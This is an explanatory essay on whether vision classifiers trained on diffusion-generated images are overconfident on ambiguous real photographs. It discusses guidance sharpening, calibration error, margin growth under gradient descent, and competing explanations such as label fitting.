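# Do typical-looking generated images make vision models overconfident on ambiguous real inputs?

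## Generated training images, confidence and ambiguity

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "lorry". Developers build one by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels on many pictures. For a long time the pictures were photographs and people wrote the labels, which is slow and expensive. Developers can now also get training pictures from text-to-image generators, which produce images from written descriptions. A synthetic-trained model is a vision model whose training images came wholly or mainly from such a generator.

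Image generators tend to produce typical examples of a class, with the object shown clearly and from a common angle. Real photos also include half-hidden objects, clutter, blur, and shapes that could belong to either of two classes. A model trained on generated images may see too few pictures like these, and then give confident answers on real photos where it should be uncertain.

### From a prompt to a labelled picture

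To make a labelled training set with a generator, a developer writes a prompt that names a class, samples an image and labels it with that class. Repeating this a few hundred times per class produces a dataset without anyone having to look at the images. Each image gets a one-hot label, which assigns all the probability to one class. A soft label would spread probability over several classes, such as 0.6 cyclist and 0.4 pedestrian, but a prompt that names only one class doesn't provide those probabilities.

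Methods for generating training images differ mostly in the prompt. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, describe two methods for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Fan and colleagues used only the class name as the prompt and generated 16 million images. Sarıyıldız and colleagues added a broader category and a location, producing prompts such as "mountain bike, bicycle inside parking garage", and generated 1.2 million. In *Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026), the language model Qwen 2.5 was instructed to vary camera angle, lighting and environment, and wrote 100 prompts per class. The resulting images of white storks were much more diverse than those generated from "A photo of a white stork".

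In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, once from the class name alone and once from the name plus a detailed caption of a real photograph. They then trained standard classifiers on each set of 100,000 images and tested them on real photographs. They also used generated images to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so with class-name prompts they built the classifier without using any real photographs.

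### How noise becomes an image

The generators in that comparison are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise of many strengths to real pictures and fit a network that estimates the noise from the noisy picture. Generation runs the other way. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the basic sampler, which works roughly like this:

1. Start from a grid of pure random noise.
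2. Run the network on the grid to estimate the noise in it. Subtracting that noise gives a guess at the clean picture.
3. Move the grid part of the way towards the guess, and add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat at a lower noise level until no noise remains.

At the start, the best guess is a blurry average of every clean picture that could be under the noise. The early steps therefore set the layout, such as where the road runs and how large the figure is, and the later steps add details such as spokes and shoelaces. The original method needs about 1,000 steps, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 50 for most of their generators.

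The direction of each move comes from the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy pictures. It gives the small change to every pixel that would most quickly make the picture more probable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that estimating the noise is the same task as estimating the score, up to a scaling factor. A network that takes the prompt as an extra input gives a conditional score, which leads towards pictures that are probable for that prompt. With a blank prompt, it gives an unconditional score, which leads towards probable pictures of any kind.

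Following the conditional score alone tends to produce pictures only loosely related to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced what is now the standard remedy. They trained one network for both jobs by blanking out the label at random during training. At every sampling step they ran it with the label and without, and exaggerated the difference:

guided score = unconditional score + γ × (conditional score − unconditional score)

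Here γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 the rule returns the plain conditional score, and above 1 it overshoots. If the unconditional score for some pixel is 1 and the conditional score is 3, then γ = 2 gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and γ = 6 gives 13. (Ho and Salimans count their guidance strength w from zero, so γ = 1 + w.)

Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their diversity, so Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a mild γ = 2. In toy experiments, Zhao and Schwing (2025, *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*) found that guidance pushes samples away from the regions where classes meet, so the loss of diversity may not be random.

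### What training rewards in a classifier

A classifier's last layer gives one raw number per class, also called a score though it has nothing to do with the score of a diffusion model. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Scores of 2 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for lorry become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three scores raises the cyclist's probability to 0.87 but doesn't change the ranking. This is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, which is one way of sharpening them. Two models can therefore make identical predictions on every picture with very different confidence.

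Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-hot label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Averaged over many pictures, this loss is smallest when the network's predicted probability matches the rate at which the label occurs. Suppose the network cannot tell 100 pictures apart, and 60 are labelled cyclist and 40 pedestrian. If it gives "cyclist" the probability q on all of them, the average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. The loss is 0.67 there and 1.23 at q = 0.95. Lai and colleagues derive the general two-outcome version in a passage on learning from human preferences. The loss is the sum of a constant fixed by the labels and a term that measures the distance between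 predicted and observed rates, and training changes only the second term.

The model therefore minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the true class probabilities, meaning the chance of each class given only what the image shows, as long as the training set contains such images with labels in the right proportions. This holds even when the labels are one-hot. For example, a perfectly faithful generator running at γ = 1, with prompts for cyclists and pedestrians in their real proportions, would produce the ambiguous shape under both prompts in a 60:40 ratio, so the labels taken together would reflect the ambiguity. But if the shape appears only under "cyclist", the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, and if the shape never appears, the loss contains no term for it.

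Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that if generated data leaves part of the real distribution uncovered, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be near-optimal on generated data and near the worst possible on the uncovered part. No amount of generated data will reveal the failure. They deliberately constructed such a classifier on ImageNet-style pictures, with an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Across ordinarily trained networks, however, error on generated and real images correlated positively. A gap in the training images may lead to overconfidence there but doesn't guarantee it, because what a network does in the gap depends on its architecture, starting values and training algorithm. The theorem itself concerns wrong answers, not confidence.

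### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to the class it predicts. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 are correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the predictions. Singh and colleagues use 20 groups. Three are enough to show the arithmetic, here on 100 predictions:

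| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model's confidence differs from its accuracy by eight percentage points on average. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so the model's underconfidence in group C adds to the total just as the gaps in the other groups do. ECE also averages over the whole test set, so a model can look well calibrated on an ordinary test set and still be badly overconfident on the ambiguous pictures. Suppose 2 pictures in 100 are ambiguous, and the model answers them with confidence 0.95 but gets only 60% right. Those pictures can add at most 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 to the ECE.

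Nor does skill at telling classes apart settle the matter. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), models trained on generated scans and models trained on real ones separated cases about equally well, yet their calibration differed. The synthetic-trained models came closer to the ideal for pneumonia and kidney stones, while on other tasks they tended to overestimate the risk of disease. (Overestimated risk is not quite overconfidence. A model that gives a healthy patient a 40% chance of disease, when 10% would be right, predicts "healthy" with too little confidence.)

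### Three kinds of difficult input

An ambiguous input is an image whose content does not determine its class, so well-informed observers would disagree about it. For example, a dashcam frame taken at dusk might show an upright shape far down the road, a dozen pixels tall, that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist seen from behind. If 100 people labeled it, perhaps 60 would answer "cyclist". Researchers often use votes like these to estimate the true class probabilities.

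A hard input is one that models often get wrong, although its class may be clear to a person. An example is a cyclist in a flapping rain cape, half hidden by a parked van, with one wheel and a handlebar showing. Most drivers would recognise the rider at once. If a model fails on half of such frames, its confidence on them should be near 0.5, but this is a stopgap, because a better model would classify them correctly and with high confidence.

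Some inputs are unlike anything in training, such as a sofa lying across the lane. No split of probability among cyclist, pedestrian and lorry is correct for such an image, so the model should flag it as unfamiliar.

Benchmarks cover these kinds of input unevenly. Singh and colleagues' calibration test covers hard inputs because it uses ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. For unfamiliar inputs, they use scenes and wildlife from three other collections and check whether the model's top probability drops below a threshold. Neither test isolates ambiguity. *ScoreMix* (2025), which generates training images by blending two identities, distinguishes images that are difficult because they lie close to a class boundary from those that are difficult because of poor quality. Only closeness to a boundary resembles ambiguity as used here, but people would not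 necessarily disagree about images near a boundary in a model's feature space.

Low confidence is correct for the shape at dusk because the camera never captured the missing information, so a larger network or longer training cannot recover it. If about 60 of every 100 such frames show cyclists, a model that answers "cyclist" at 0.95 is overconfident by 35 percentage points, and its training loss on those frames would be higher than if it answered at 0.6. A good answer would still assign almost no probability to "lorry".

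### The claim under dispute

The claim has two parts. The first is that image generators omit difficult views (occlusion, clutter, blur and shapes that fall between classes). The second is that models trained on generated images become overconfident on ambiguous real inputs. Each part needs its own evidence, and even good evidence for both would not show that the missing views cause the overconfidence, since it could have other causes.

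Supporters can point to Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), who tried to supplement scarce photographs of simulated injuries with generated images. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, they report that even plausible generated images were often simplified and easier to classify than real ones. Sceptics suggest other causes, such as unrealistic texture or the training method. Singh and colleagues found that supervised models trained on synthetic images were less well calibrated than those trained on real images. Self-supervised models, which learn image features without class labels, were about as well calibrated whether trained on synthetic or real images, although their final layer was trained on real photographs. Real datasets can also lose ambiguous images, as when Zhang and colleagues cut their own from 566 images to 362 by discarding those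 with ambiguous labels or low quality. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, take a third position, treating the problem as one of selection and labelling. They favour generated images near class boundaries and give them soft labels, because one-hot labels can be overconfident there.

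## The case that typical images teach false certainty

Developers raise the guidance scale to get images that match their prompts, but in theory this also changes how often a borderline picture appears under each label. This is the strongest argument that typical images cause overconfidence, because it applies even to a classifier that learns perfectly. Another argument applies when guidance is so strong that hardly any borderline pictures are left, so the training algorithm alone determines how confident the classifier is between the classes. Both arguments are derivations about an idealised generator and learner, not experimental results.

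### How guidance changes the mix of labels

Suppose a generator has learned the real distribution of pictures exactly. Let p(x) be how common a picture x is, and p(c|x) the true probability that it belongs to class c. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is the gradient of log p(c|x). Multiplying that difference by γ does the same as raising p(c|x) to the power γ, so ideal guidance samples pictures for class c in proportion to

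p(x) × p(c|x)^γ

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) explains that a power γ above 1 sharpens the classifier implicit in this formula, which favours the best examples of the class. At γ = 1, pictures appear at their natural rate within the class. At γ = 7.5, a picture certain to show a cyclist keeps a weight of 1, while one with a 0.6 chance of showing a cyclist has a weight of 0.02.

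Now a developer generates equal numbers of images for each class and trains a classifier on them. Picture x appears under label c at the rate p(x) × p(c|x)^γ / Z_c, where Z_c is a class constant that makes the rates for that class sum to 1. A perfect learner predicts the share of x's appearances that carry each label. The factor p(x) is the same for every class and cancels:

learned probability of c = (p(c|x)^γ / Z_c) / sum over all classes k of (p(k|x)^γ / Z_k)

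If the class constants are equal, these are the true probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled, which sharpens them. At γ = 2, the dusk shape that is a cyclist 60 times in 100 appears under the two prompts in a ratio of 0.36 to 0.16, which gives cyclist a probability of 69%. At γ = 7.5, the probability is 95%.

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model matches these label shares, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) warn in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a learner restricted to some family of predictors may miss them. The perfect learner has no such restriction, so it is perfectly calibrated on generated images. A developer who tested it on held-out generated images would find no miscalibration.

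These values of γ are realistic. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reports that γ = 2 was best for large-scale training from scratch on a version of ImageNet with few photographs in many classes. The generator's default is 10. For fine-tuning on a small number of synthetic images, the default gave higher accuracy than γ = 2 on all four datasets. Both comparisons used accuracy, which sharpening alone doesn't change, so a developer who picks γ this way wouldn't detect overconfidence.

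In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol gave the same account of an earlier method, which steers the generator with a separate classifier. When they scaled up the classifier's gradient, the classifier's probability for the intended class rose to nearly 100%.

### Two classes on a line

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let a single number x stand for everything a classifier could measure in a picture. Pedestrians scatter around −1 and cyclists around +1, each in a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two are equally common. A picture at x then shows a cyclist with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). The class constants are equal by symmetry, so ideal guidance simply multiplies the exponent by γ:

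learned probability of cyclist = 1 / (1 + e^(−2γx))

At x = 0.2 the exponent is −0.4 and the true probability is 0.60. With γ = 2 the exponent becomes −0.8, and with γ = 7.5 it becomes −3.

| γ | Learned probability of cyclist at x = 0.2 | Generated images on the other class's side of 0 | Average confidence on real inputs | Accuracy on real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
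| 2 | 0.69 | 6% | 92% | 84% |
| 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.07% | 98% | 84% |

Accuracy stays the same because all three classifiers switch from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" at x = 0, but the range of inputs around that boundary where the classifier is unsure shrinks. The correct confidence is below 0.8 for about a third of real pictures in this example, while the classifier trained at γ = 7.5 gives a confidence that low for only 4% of real pictures.

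The result doesn't depend much on the exact formula for guidance. If the generated classes are normal distributions centred at −m and +m with variance v, the exponent is −2mx/v. Moving the centres out to −2 and +2 has the same effect on the classifier as γ = 2, and so does halving the variance. Any process that pushes the classes apart or makes each one less varied will steepen the curve. Ho and Salimans plotted the ideal guided distribution for three classes in two dimensions and found that each class moved away from the others and bunched into a smaller region.

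It also doesn't matter that a text-to-image generator can draw far more than cyclists and pedestrians. Other subjects change how common each picture is under a prompt by the same factor for both classes, so the factor cancels.

### When the boundary moves

The example's symmetry hides the effect of unequal class frequencies. Suppose that cyclists make up a fifth of the pictures from which the generator learned. The odds are then even at x = 0.69, because a picture has to look more like a cyclist to make up for their rarity. At γ = 1 the class constants are the class frequencies, 0.2 and 0.8. Training on equal numbers of each class divides them out and moves the boundary to x = 0.

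At γ = 2 the constants are about 0.12 and 0.72. Cyclists lose a larger share of their weight than pedestrians because more of their pictures are in doubt. The learned boundary is at x = 0.24, where γ times the true log odds equals the logarithm of the ratio of the constants. A picture at x = 0.2 now falls on the pedestrian side, with a learned pedestrian probability of 0.54. The true probability, given how rare cyclists are, is 0.73, so the classifier is underconfident there. Unequal constants can therefore change which pictures the model gets wrong, and sharpening around a shifted boundary does not raise confidence on every input.

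There is a known correction for class frequencies alone. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its raw score, and notes that the result is unbiased only if the model is calibrated on its training distribution. With guided images, the amounts to subtract also depend on γ and on how much the classes overlap, and a developer can't determine either from the training set.

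### When no images lie between the classes

So far we have assumed unlimited images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues generated 500 per class. With that many images in the example, a training set at γ = 1 would include about 80 cyclists on the pedestrian side of zero and about 80 pedestrians on the cyclist side. At γ = 2, there would be about 30 of each. At γ = 7.5, the expected number is below one, and about half of such training sets would have no image on the wrong side.

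Data are separable when some boundary puts every training image on the correct side, and cross-entropy loss then has no minimum. Suppose every generated pedestrian lies at x = −1 or below, every cyclist lies at x = 1 or above, and the classifier gives "cyclist" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−kx)), where training can adjust the steepness k. Raising k always lowers the loss. For the images nearest the boundary, the loss is 0.31 at k = 1, 0.007 at k = 5, and 0.0000003 at k = 15. At x = 0.2, where the training set has no images, the same increases in k raise the probability of "cyclist" from 0.55 to 0.73 to 0.95.

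Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in the long run, gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit. They also proved that the boundary turns towards the maximum-margin position, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training images. The algorithm favours this position even though nobody specifies it, because once the loss is small, only the images closest to the boundary still contribute noticeably to the updates.

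The boundary can be in the wrong place. Suppose the generator nearly always draws cyclists from the side, so that their images start at x = 2, while pedestrian images still reach x = −1. The boundary with the widest margin is then at x = 0.5. The model now classifies the picture at x = 0.2 as a pedestrian, and further training pushes its confidence towards certainty, although 60% of such pictures show cyclists.

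The weights grow slowly, however, with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In the symmetrical example, reaching k = 15 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching k = 5. A real classifier's confidence in the gap therefore depends heavily on when its developers stop training and on any penalty they place on large weights.

Deep networks behave similarly under some conditions. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that in a broad class of networks, the weights grow without bound and a normalised margin increases nearly monotonically. This class includes networks with residual connections, a standard component of image classifiers. The proof assumes two classes and an exponential loss, and applies only once the training loss is very small.

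The training algorithm also affects which boundary a model learns. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, settled on a different boundary on the same data. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews results on linear models in which Adam maximises a margin that depends on the largest single weight instead of the sum of squared weights. Two developers who train on identical images with different algorithms could get different answers on the same ambiguous photograph.

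Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for far longer than usual:

| Training passes | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on new photographs during training, but the average penalty more than doubled because the network became much more confident in its remaining mistakes. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in a real network, but weak evidence against generated images in particular, since every picture in the experiment was a photograph.

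Training data can also be separable without a gap in the images, because a model with more adjustable numbers than training examples can fit contradictory labels by memorising them. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers of this kind on noisy labels. The calibration error stayed above a fixed level if training ran to convergence, but if training stopped at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approached the true ones as the number of examples grew. Finding that moment in their proof requires knowing the true answer. Real datasets can also have a gap if their curators discard ambiguous pictures, as Zhang and colleagues did.

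Early stopping would help less with sharpening, because it brings the model's probabilities closer to those of the training distribution. If guidance has already shifted a picture's class probabilities from 60:40 to 95:5, a model stopped at the right time will still learn 95:5.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Sharpening and the gap are different failures, though both produce a confident answer about the dusk shape. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true class probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing those probabilities. More training examples should reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

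If guidance distorts how dusk shapes are divided among the labels, the model learns the wrong probabilities from the examples it has. If the training set contains no such shapes, the model should flag the input as unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier has no separate output for that, so its class probabilities have to express both ambiguity between labels and unfamiliarity.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, show that the spread of a network's probabilities is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. They added digits with several plausible readings to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained networks on the mixture. The networks correctly spread their probabilities widely on ambiguous digits, but on pictures of clothing, which they had never seen, the spread was arbitrary. The researchers also trained five networks on one-dimensional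 data with a gap in the middle. All five were reliably unsure at the ambiguous points in the training data, but inside the gap some were confident and others were not.

Training several networks on the same guided images could help tell the two failures apart. If sharpening is the cause, the networks should all give the dusk shape about 0.95, since each has learned the same distorted proportions, whereas they are more likely to disagree if the cause is a gap. The test isn't conclusive, because networks that share an architecture and a training algorithm may also be biased toward the same boundary. Adding more images at the same γ would tend to fill a gap, but would only reinforce the sharpened answer.

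*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of network is almost always confident on inputs far outside its training data, such as the sofa in the road. This result is less relevant to ambiguous inputs, because the probability has to pass through 0.5 somewhere between two classes. But the range of inputs on which the model is uncertain may be very narrow or in the wrong place.

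### Where the idealisation fails

Real samplers don't draw from the ideal distribution, because they apply guidance to noisy pictures at every step. Sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from sharpening the clean one and then adding noise. Bradley and Nakkiran proved with simple examples that two standard samplers miss the ideal distribution in different ways. For the pair of classes used above, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that strong guidance pushes almost every sample far from the other class, much further than the ideal formula would.

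The errors in these simple cases run in the same direction. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) shows that for mixtures of normal distributions, guidance can only raise the probability that a sample belongs to its intended class, and Zhao and Schwing describe strong guidance with a well-trained classifier as avoiding ambiguous areas completely. So the exact figures of 0.69 and 0.95 probably don't carry over to real generators, but the claim that guidance pulls classes apart looks safer. If samplers overshoot as far as Chidambaram and colleagues found, there will be few images near x = 0.2 under either label, and that gap will matter more than the sharpened proportions.

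The ideal formula and these simple cases also assume that the generator's conditional and unconditional scores are consistent with each other. Ho and Salimans noted that the difference between two network estimates need not correspond to any classifier. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, object to the usual toy model, in which each class is one component of a richer whole. They instead model the whole as a single crude blob and each class as a richer mixture, because unconditional generators produce worse pictures than conditional ones in practice. In their model, guidance still exaggerates class features and reduces variety, but p(c|x)^γ no longer describes its effect well.

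The perfect learner is also an idealisation. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which plain logistic regression produces wrong probabilities even with unlimited, undistorted data. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, but the fitted curve has to slope, and at x = 0.9 it gives about 0.79. A model's functional form alone can therefore make it overconfident on ambiguous inputs.

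Large modern networks are more flexible, and Błasiok and colleagues argue that they are often calibrated because training would already have found any simple adjustment that lowered the loss. This supports the sharpening argument, since a network that matches its training distribution will also match a distorted one. But the argument then predicts overconfidence on ordinary photographs too, as the table for the two-class example shows, and Singh and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic images were mostly well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures. (They suggest that noise in real data may explain why models trained on photographs did better on ImageNet-A.) A defender could plausibly answer that sharpening has little effect there because few ImageNet photographs lie near a class boundary, but that would make the effect much smaller in practice than in the example.

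The argument's most serious weakness is its account of which pictures go missing. The ideal formula penalises only doubt about the class. If the visible wheel and handlebar make "cyclist" 99% certain, the picture of the cyclist in the flapping rain cape, half hidden by a van, keeps a weight of 0.93 even at γ = 7.5. A blurry picture keeps just as much weight if its class is as clear. If generators do leave out occluded and blurry views, something else must be responsible, such as short prompts or the habits of the people who took the original photographs. Sharpening would do little harm on such a picture anyway, since 0.99 is already close to 1. A model that fails on it probably never learned to recognise a cyclist from a wheel and a handlebar.

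Ambiguous pictures can be sharp. Labellers may disagree about whether a person pushing a bicycle across a junction, in full view and good light, is a "cyclist" or a "pedestrian". Ideal guidance would make such a picture rare under both prompts, and checking the dataset only for blur and occlusion would not reveal the loss.

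## The case for other causes

Image classifiers were overconfident before generated training data came into use. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that the accurate networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, which were trained on photographs, were systematically more confident than their accuracy justified. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) cites many later studies that confirmed this. A study that finds overconfidence in a model trained on generated images therefore still has to show that those images contributed to it.

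### Fitting labels too closely

The usual explanation for overconfidence starts with the training loss. If a network can distinguish a picture from every other picture in the training set, it can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence in that picture's label, even if the picture shows an ambiguous shape at dusk. Large networks can usually make this distinction. Early in training, they mostly learn features that many pictures share, which also helps on new photographs. Later, they lower the loss mainly by raising their confidence on pictures they already classify correctly.

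Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed this process in a standard network on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was lowest after about 60 of 200 passes through the data. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while ECE climbed to about 3.4% by the end. The researchers then split the images by how confident the network had been at pass 60. Confidence stayed high on the images it had been sure about and rose to nearly the same level on the ones it had been unsure about. ECE followed the same course in a language model that answered multiple-choice questions, so the pattern isn't limited to images.

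In that experiment, inputs counted as doubtful when the network had low confidence in its classification. The doubtful group therefore mixes hard inputs with ambiguous ones, and higher confidence on a hard input is justified if the network has since learned to recognise it.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared confidence with human opinion instead. They used CIFAR-10H, which adds about 51 human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. They checked each prediction against a label drawn at random from that photograph's votes, so if 60% of people saw a cat, the answer "cat" counted as correct 60% of the time. Measured this way, a network with 97.3% accuracy was clearly overconfident, with an ECE of 5.0%, and a second network with a different design had the same ECE. Even after a standard correction, the gap between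 confidence and votes widened steadily as people disagreed more. The typical-image argument is meant to explain this same symptom, but these networks had learned from photographs.

### What one-hot labels can teach

One-hot labels alone need not cause overconfidence. Although each label records a single answer with no uncertainty, an ideal learner still learns the true probabilities if the labels occur in the true proportions. For example, suppose 60% of people would label a certain shape at dusk "cyclist". If a different, randomly chosen person labels each of 100 indistinguishable shapes, about 60 will get that label, and the learner will estimate the probability as 0.6.

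If 51 people vote on each shape and the developer keeps the majority label, nearly all 100 shapes become "cyclist", and the ideal learner answers with a probability close to 1. The labels still have the same format, but they no longer preserve the original class proportions. With enough voters, a majority vote has the same effect as sharpening the true class probabilities with an unlimited power.

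Tao and colleagues have a result that comes close to testing this. They used temperature scaling, which divides all of a finished network's raw scores by one number, T. That is the same as raising its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a T above 1 softens them. The researchers chose T using half of the CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other half:

| Labels used to choose T | T | ECE against human votes |
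|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 2.03 | 4.3% |
| One randomly drawn human label per photograph | about 3.2 | about 1.5% |
| All human votes | 3.18 | 1.5% |

A single one-hot label per photograph, drawn at random from the votes, did as well as the full set of votes. Majority labels, however, can worsen calibration. In a toy dataset where one cluster of points had a true split of 70:30 but always carried the majority label, temperature scaling cut the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE against the true split from 6.3% to 9.6%.

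Choosing T is an easy case because a method with one adjustable number cannot memorise 5,000 labels, whereas a network with millions of them can, and it usually sees each photograph with only one label. The labels alone therefore don't fully explain this kind of overconfidence, which requires either labels in the wrong proportions or a learner that falls short of the ideal, for instance by fitting each label separately.

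The size of the effect depends on the measure used. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, also compared majority labels with human votes on CIFAR-10H and found that three networks needed roughly 30% more softening to match the votes. Yet the extra softening improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and vote shares, by only 0.002 to 0.003, from 0.139 for the middle-sized network. Tao and colleagues saw an equally small change in their network's Brier score, while its ECE fell by about two thirds. These figures are compatible because the Brier score squares each gap, and a gap of four percentage points squared is only about 0.002.

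Some networks trained on photographs are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found this on ordinary ImageNet photographs with ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three recent designs that combine extensive pretraining with strong measures against overfitting. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, mostly because of underconfidence. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. The training recipe can evidently change confidence a lot in either direction, so a comparison between real and generated training images means little unless both use the same recipe.

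Supporters of the typical-image argument can accept all of this. If the training recipe alone makes networks overconfident, it should do so with both photographs and generated images, so the dispute is about whether generated images add to the overconfidence. Singh and colleagues found that supervised models trained on synthetic images were less well calibrated than those trained on real ones, which suggests that generated images do add to it, although the comparison did not separate ambiguous inputs from the rest. The two causes could also reinforce each other. Strongly guided images are easier to separate into classes, so the training loss should approach zero sooner, and more of the training run would then go to raising the network's confidence.

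### Differences people do not see

A generated image can look like an ordinary photograph and still carry traces that a network detects easily. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish real images from the output of generators trained on the same datasets. Most of the classifiers were more than 98% accurate. For one generator trained on ImageNet, a standard network reached 99.95%, and the traces were detectable at every level of detail except the coarsest. When both sets of images came from the same generator, accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it should if the classifiers respond to actual differences between the sets.

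People are less sensitive to such traces. Volunteers in the same study could only guess when they had to sort the output of two generators of similar quality, which classifiers did with ease. (They compared generators with each other. The study doesn't show how well people separate generated images from photographs.)

Missing ambiguity cannot explain accuracy this high. Most pictures are clear, and if generated sets lacked only the ambiguous ones, a classifier could not tell clear generated pictures from clear real ones. Nearly every generated image must therefore differ from real images in some other way.

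Odunlami and colleagues largely ruled out the choice of scene as the cause. They used a vision-language model to describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, then gave the descriptions to four recent generators. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set, and HunyuanImage 3.0, which takes a lot of computing power to run, recreated 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200 generated images. A classifier built on V-JEPA, a network trained without ImageNet, still separated real from generated images with very high, though not perfect, accuracy.

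The same researchers built their adversarial classifier, which did well on generated images and got nearly every photograph wrong, by training a network on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with inverted labels. If the two kinds of image had overlapped much, the labels would have contradicted each other and no network could have fitted both. The network fitted both almost perfectly, so it could treat photographs quite differently from generated images. However, ordinary training doesn't include inverted labels, and Odunlami and colleagues expect that such a classifier would almost never arise without them.

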